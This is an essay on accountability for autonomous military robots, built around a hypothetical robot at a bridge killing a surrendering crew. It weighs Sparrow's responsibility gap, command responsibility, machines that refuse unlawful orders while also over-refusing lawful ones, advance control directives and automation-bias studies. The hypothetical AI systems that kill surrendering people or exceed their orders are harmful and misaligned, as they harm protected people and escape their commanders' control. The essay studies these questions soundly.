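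The restrictions also have military disadvantages. The enemy at Alder was about thirty soldiers on foot, and this order forbids the robots to shoot at any of them, so the commander must keep a platoon on the north bank as well. If the enemy jams the radio, the robots will hold fire even if tanks drive up to the bridge. The commander could add a branch allowing the robots to engage armoured vehicles on the northern road without approval if radio contact fails before 1300. The commander would be making that decision in advance, for one hour and one stretch of road, and it might well be lawful if the road had no civilians on it. But the robots would select their own targets during that hour, so under the directive the weapon would need approval for autonomous use.

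A grammar could make all the added fields compulsory for armed robots, so that a parser would reject the short version of the order. But a hurried officer could still enter "any vehicle" as the target and 2099 as the year the task ends. The officials who approve the weapon could set a limit for each field, such as four hours or one square kilometre, and software could then reject any order that exceeded a limit.

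## Who is responsible when a machine acts on an order

At 1412 an armoured vehicle drives towards the bridge at Alder. One of the four robots on the north bank requests permission to fire, and B Company's commander approves. A few seconds later the vehicle stops and its crew hangs a white sheet from the hatch. The robot fires anyway, killing three people who were trying to surrender. The order was clear, the robot stayed within every limit in it, and a server logged all the messages. If a soldier had seen the sheet and fired, a court could try that soldier for a war crime.

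### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined a similar case. An aircraft under the control of an AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not mistaken them for anyone else, and there was no confusion in its orders. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical, in these steps:

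1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for these deaths unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for them, because orders influence an autonomous machine but do not determine what it does.
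4. The machine cannot answer for them, because that would require punishing it, and it cannot suffer.
5. Since nobody can answer for the deaths, an army should not use the weapon.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow argues that someone must answer for killing in war, partly out of respect for the people killed. In his view, killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without defendants. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

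Sparrow writes that blaming programmers for what an autonomous machine does would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This comparison understates the responsibility of manufacturers, who, unlike parents, build to a specification, test their product for months and sell it to an army. A manufacturer that never checked whether its robot recognised a white flag would be negligent, and Sparrow's argument allows for blaming it.

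Few people want to hold the robot itself responsible, but *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) objects that Sparrow's argument relies on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions yet bears no responsibility for them. Sparrow's best answer is the child soldier, who chooses whom to shoot but is too young to bear full blame. This example shows that the idea is coherent, but it also weakens step 3 of the argument, because most people readily blame the adult who gave the child a rifle.

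So Sparrow's argument depends mainly on whether the commander can answer for the deaths. A clear, recorded order lets an investigator separate cases that the argument treats alike, but it does not refute Sparrow, who already assumed that the orders were clear.

| What happened at Alder | Who most plausibly answers |
|---|---|
| The order told the robots to fire on anyone who approached, surrendering or not | The commander |
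| The robot could not recognise surrender, and the commander knew | The commander, and whoever supplied the robot for this task |
| The robot could not recognise surrender, and the manufacturer hid it | The manufacturer |
| The robot had passed honest, thorough tests and failed in a way nobody had reason to expect | Possibly nobody |

Only the case in the last row leaves a gap in responsibility, and it looks like the kind of accident that Sparrow accepts. If such failures became common, commanders would know about them and could fairly be held responsible for using the robots anyway.

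### What a commander can foresee

Armies generally reply to Sparrow that the commander who sends a weapon into action is responsible for what it does, as with artillery. Gunners know that some shells will land off target, and the officer who orders the fire accepts that risk. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but not for ones that really choose their own targets, because the commander would take the blame for choices he or she did not control.

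A commander rarely needs to foresee a particular event to be fairly held responsible for the decision that led to it. Suppose tests show that the robots fire on a surrendering crew once in every 1,000 engagements. An order that allows six engagements then carries a risk of about 0.6 per cent. The commander cannot know which crew might die, but can decide whether holding the bridge is worth that risk and answer for the decision. More of the responsibility belongs to anyone who should have measured the risk and did not, or who concealed it.

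This reply leaves part of Sparrow's problem unsolved. If a commander takes a reasonable risk and the result looks like a war crime, the commander can answer for the risk, but nobody has done anything as bad as the result. A senior officer could promise beforehand to answer for whatever the robots do, which would give the victims' relatives someone to hold responsible and the officer a reason to be careful. But a promise cannot make someone guilty, so it justifies dismissal and compensation better than prison.

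In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon explain why philosophers keep disagreeing about responsibility gaps. Some think people are responsible only if they had certain capacities, such as control and knowledge. Others think responsibility comes from our practices of blaming and praising one another. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and believed in such gaps. Armed forces use both ideas. A navy may dismiss a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain was asleep, but a criminal court would ask what the captain did wrong.

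### Command responsibility and unlawful orders

The law already makes commanders answer for some crimes they did not order, under the doctrine of command responsibility. The 1998 Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, holds commanders responsible if they had effective control of the forces that committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution. The United States has not joined the court, but an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on a similar basis in 1945.

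The doctrine of command responsibility fits robots badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A robot has no guilty intention, so its killing of the crew may not count as a crime. The duties behind the doctrine are easier to apply to robots. If the robot had ignored a white flag at 1300 and the commander had left it switched on, the deaths at 1412 would look like the commander's own doing. A prosecutor could then charge the commander directly, provided the court accepted recklessness as enough for that crime.

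Soldiers must normally obey orders, but obedience is no defence if an order was manifestly unlawful, meaning that anyone could see it was criminal. In October 1956, Israel brought forward a curfew on Arab villages with so little notice that people working away from home did not hear of it. Border police had orders to shoot anyone outside after five o'clock. At Kafr Qasim they obeyed and killed nearly 50 villagers returning home. Officers near other villages had the same order but let the workers through. The court that convicted some of the Kafr Qasim policemen wrote that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order.

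That order would pass a grammar check, and the officers who prevented more deaths did so by disobeying it.

### Machines that decline orders

*Built-in refusal* is the closest substitute for the soldier's refusal. Arkin's ethical governor could block an attack, and the Dutch agents in Kibowi could turn down a task their unit could not do. This works for rules that software can check, such as a ban on firing at people on foot. *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* also expects intelligent machines to point out contradictory goals, which could expose some bad orders before anyone acts on them.

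*Referral back to a human* helps when the machine can detect that something is doubtful. But the officer who gave the order may simply confirm it when asked. A machine should be able to send some questions to someone else, such as a legal adviser or a higher headquarters.

*Review before release* means a second officer or a lawyer approves the order before any machine receives it. This is the best check on an order that is unlawful as written, like the one at Kafr Qasim. It cannot replace the other two checks, because someone who reviews the order at 1100 cannot know that a white sheet will appear at 1412.

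The main argument for machines that decline orders is that a commander who wants a massacre has always needed people willing to carry it out, and machines that accept every well-formed order remove that need. Fear of punishment also can't keep a machine from refusing, and testers can check its refusals before a war, which they can hardly do with a platoon.

The main argument against machines that refuse unlawful orders is that they would often refuse lawful ones too. Suppose commanders send 1,000 attack orders, two of which are manifestly unlawful. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and declines 3 per cent of the lawful ones would decline about 32 orders, of which about 30 would be lawful. Troops could die waiting for support, and officers would soon override refusals by habit. An enemy could exploit the filter by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Commanders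 might also check their orders less carefully if they expected the machine to catch unlawful ones.

These problems count more against a broad power to refuse than against a narrow one. Designers could let a robot refuse an order only by holding fire, never by attacking something else, and only under a short list of rules its commanders had read. The robot would report which rule it had applied. A second officer could override the refusal, and the log would record both officers' names. Commanders would lose little lawful authority, and using the robots for a crime would take at least two people.

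### Orders signed in advance

Some machines act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for a person to approve each step. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed "advance control directives" for these cases in a 2023 chapter, *Meaningful Human Command* (the 2026 paper on military robots has the same main title). The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide.

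The commander starts by working through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They slow down a cyber defence that reacts faster than people can think, and speed up a long underwater patrol, so that they can judge the machine's decisions at a human pace. The commander then signs a directive on nine matters:

- what the machine can do
- the conditions it can cope with
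- the missions it may carry out
- its legal obligations
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who answers for which functions
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- what the machine must record

In the field, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and chooses among the authorised actions. Devitt writes that the machine will not be able to deviate from them. When contact resumes, it gives the commander a record of what it did. The directive should also cover failures to act. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded ship carrying citizens of the vessel's own country.

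The officer who signs the directive needs detailed knowledge of the machine. Higher commanders need to understand the directive's main decisions, and they accept ultimate responsibility for using the machine. The directive separates the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. A signature does not settle who is to blame, because Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility require that the commander was free to decide, knew the relevant facts and was capable of acting on them. An officer who signed after being told only some of the relevant facts would not meet these conditions.

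Devitt admits that the medical version has a poor record. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations beforehand rarely cover what happens. War would probably be worse, because an enemy tries to create situations that nobody has discussed. The assurance that the machine cannot deviate is also weaker than it sounds, because a machine can follow its orders exactly, as the robot at Alder did, and still misread what is in front of it.

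### The 2026 model of human command

*Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper by Hepworth and colleagues, argues that machines should have more freedom because constant human control slows decisions and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. It proposes that commanders treat capable machines somewhat like subordinates under mission command, stating their intent and setting limits. The paper revises Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines.

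| Bunker's answer in 2020 | Principles | Answer in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| No | Mutual trust | Still no |
| Yes and no | Shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative | Yes to all four, but understanding is only functional and initiative has set bounds |
| Yes | Risk acceptance | Still yes |

A machine does not meet the requirement for trust because a commander can have confidence in it, but it cannot trust the commander in return. The "yes" for risk acceptance is more doubtful. A machine can estimate a risk and keep it below a limit, but accepting a risk normally means being prepared to suffer the loss or take the blame, which a machine does not do.

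In the paper's fictional example, an unmanned vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves when the message arrives.

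The soldier reaches the hospital, so nobody has to account for what happened. If the soldier had died, the commander could have said that the vehicle exceeded its authority. The manufacturer could have replied that the order required only a notification, which the vehicle tried to send. A field in the order stating what to do when nobody replies would have prevented this dispute. The choice of default also matters, because this vehicle is allowed more freedom when it loses contact, which is sensible for an ambulance but dangerous for an armed robot.

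Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. The people in that chain helped cause the result, but each of them may have acted reasonably. Hepworth and colleagues would also hold the military unit as a whole accountable. A unit can change its training and procedures after a mistake, but a court cannot imprison it.

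### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence a weapon enough to be responsible for what it does. The conditions apply to the whole system of people, machines and institutions, so control does not always require someone to approve each attack.

*Tracking* means that the system responds, across a range of circumstances, to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. One image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies had learned to look for snow in the background. A robot would have the same defect if it had learned to recognise surrender by looking for a large flag, because every crew in its tests had waved one.

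*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That understanding can come before the event. A driver may be too drunk to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because of the earlier choice to drink.

The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the engineers at Alder knew the robot could not recognise a white sheet but thought the army was responsible for the robot's use, while the commander accepted responsibility but believed the robot could recognise one. Then nobody met the condition, even if every field in the order was complete.

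Devitt's directive mainly satisfies tracing, because the commander has to study the machine before signing. The 2026 model depends more on tracking, because the machine has to apply the commander's reasons in situations the order does not describe. Meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. For example, a commander who deliberately used a robot to kill prisoners could meet both and would still be guilty.

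### Whether supervisors notice errors

Human approval is only useful if people notice when the machine is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

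When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. These estimates adjust for differences in AI knowledge and skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while that description made almost no difference to the public.

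This is encouraging, but at an 8 per cent rate people would still approve four of every 50 wrong targets that a machine proposed. The cadets also answered before they saw the advice, so they already had an opinion, whereas an approval screen usually shows the machine's proposal first. Designers could ask for the officer's answer first, where time allows. The experiment did not test whether people notice what a machine has missed, which was the problem at Alder, where nothing alerted the commander to the sheet.

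Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, about as often as the public. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have included such advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as rejecting the advice.

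Experience and motivation seem to affect automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because many of the other participants were paid online workers with little reason to check the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more of these errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

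The design of the screen can also affect how responsible supervisors feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 online participants watch a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered each person six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Everyone could also reject all the actions offered, but people did this in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People offered one action felt less responsible than the others, while those offered two, four or six did not differ significantly.

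A button that approves a single target is close to the one-action condition. The army could hold the officer who pressed it fully responsible while the officer felt like a bystander. A useless second button might restore the officer's sense of responsibility without adding any control, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

### What a log adds to accountability

A log of formal orders would settle many of the disputes that arise over spoken orders. At Alder, it shows who ordered the defence, which limits applied, when the robot asked for permission and when the commander gave it. An investigator can quickly establish that the robot stayed within its order, then concentrate on the order, the approval and the robot's design. A log also protects subordinates whose superiors later deny what they ordered. Each order needs a digital signature like the one the naval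 researchers proposed, because otherwise a commander could claim that someone else sent it.

The entry "1412, approved" does not show what the commander understood, so it would help to store the picture the commander saw, any warnings beside it and how long they were on the screen.

The log records only what the robot did on this occasion and cannot show why it ignored the sheet. To find out, investigators could rerun the same software on the stored sensor data, once with the sheet and once with it edited out. If the robot fires both times, it probably cannot recognise that kind of surrender. This test bears directly on tracking, which concerns what a system would do in other circumstances. It is possible only if the army has kept the sensor data and the exact version of the software.

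Even a complete reconstruction might not settle who deserves the blame. Oimann and Tollon argue that tracing every cause would not by itself close a responsibility gap, because attributing moral responsibility takes more than finding causes. A log can also lead investigators to the wrong person. It records the commander's approval to the second, but contains nothing about a manager who decided two years earlier to skip the tests with white flags. Devitt calls a person who takes the blame in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. To find the manager, investigators would need the manufacturer's test reports as well as the army's orders.
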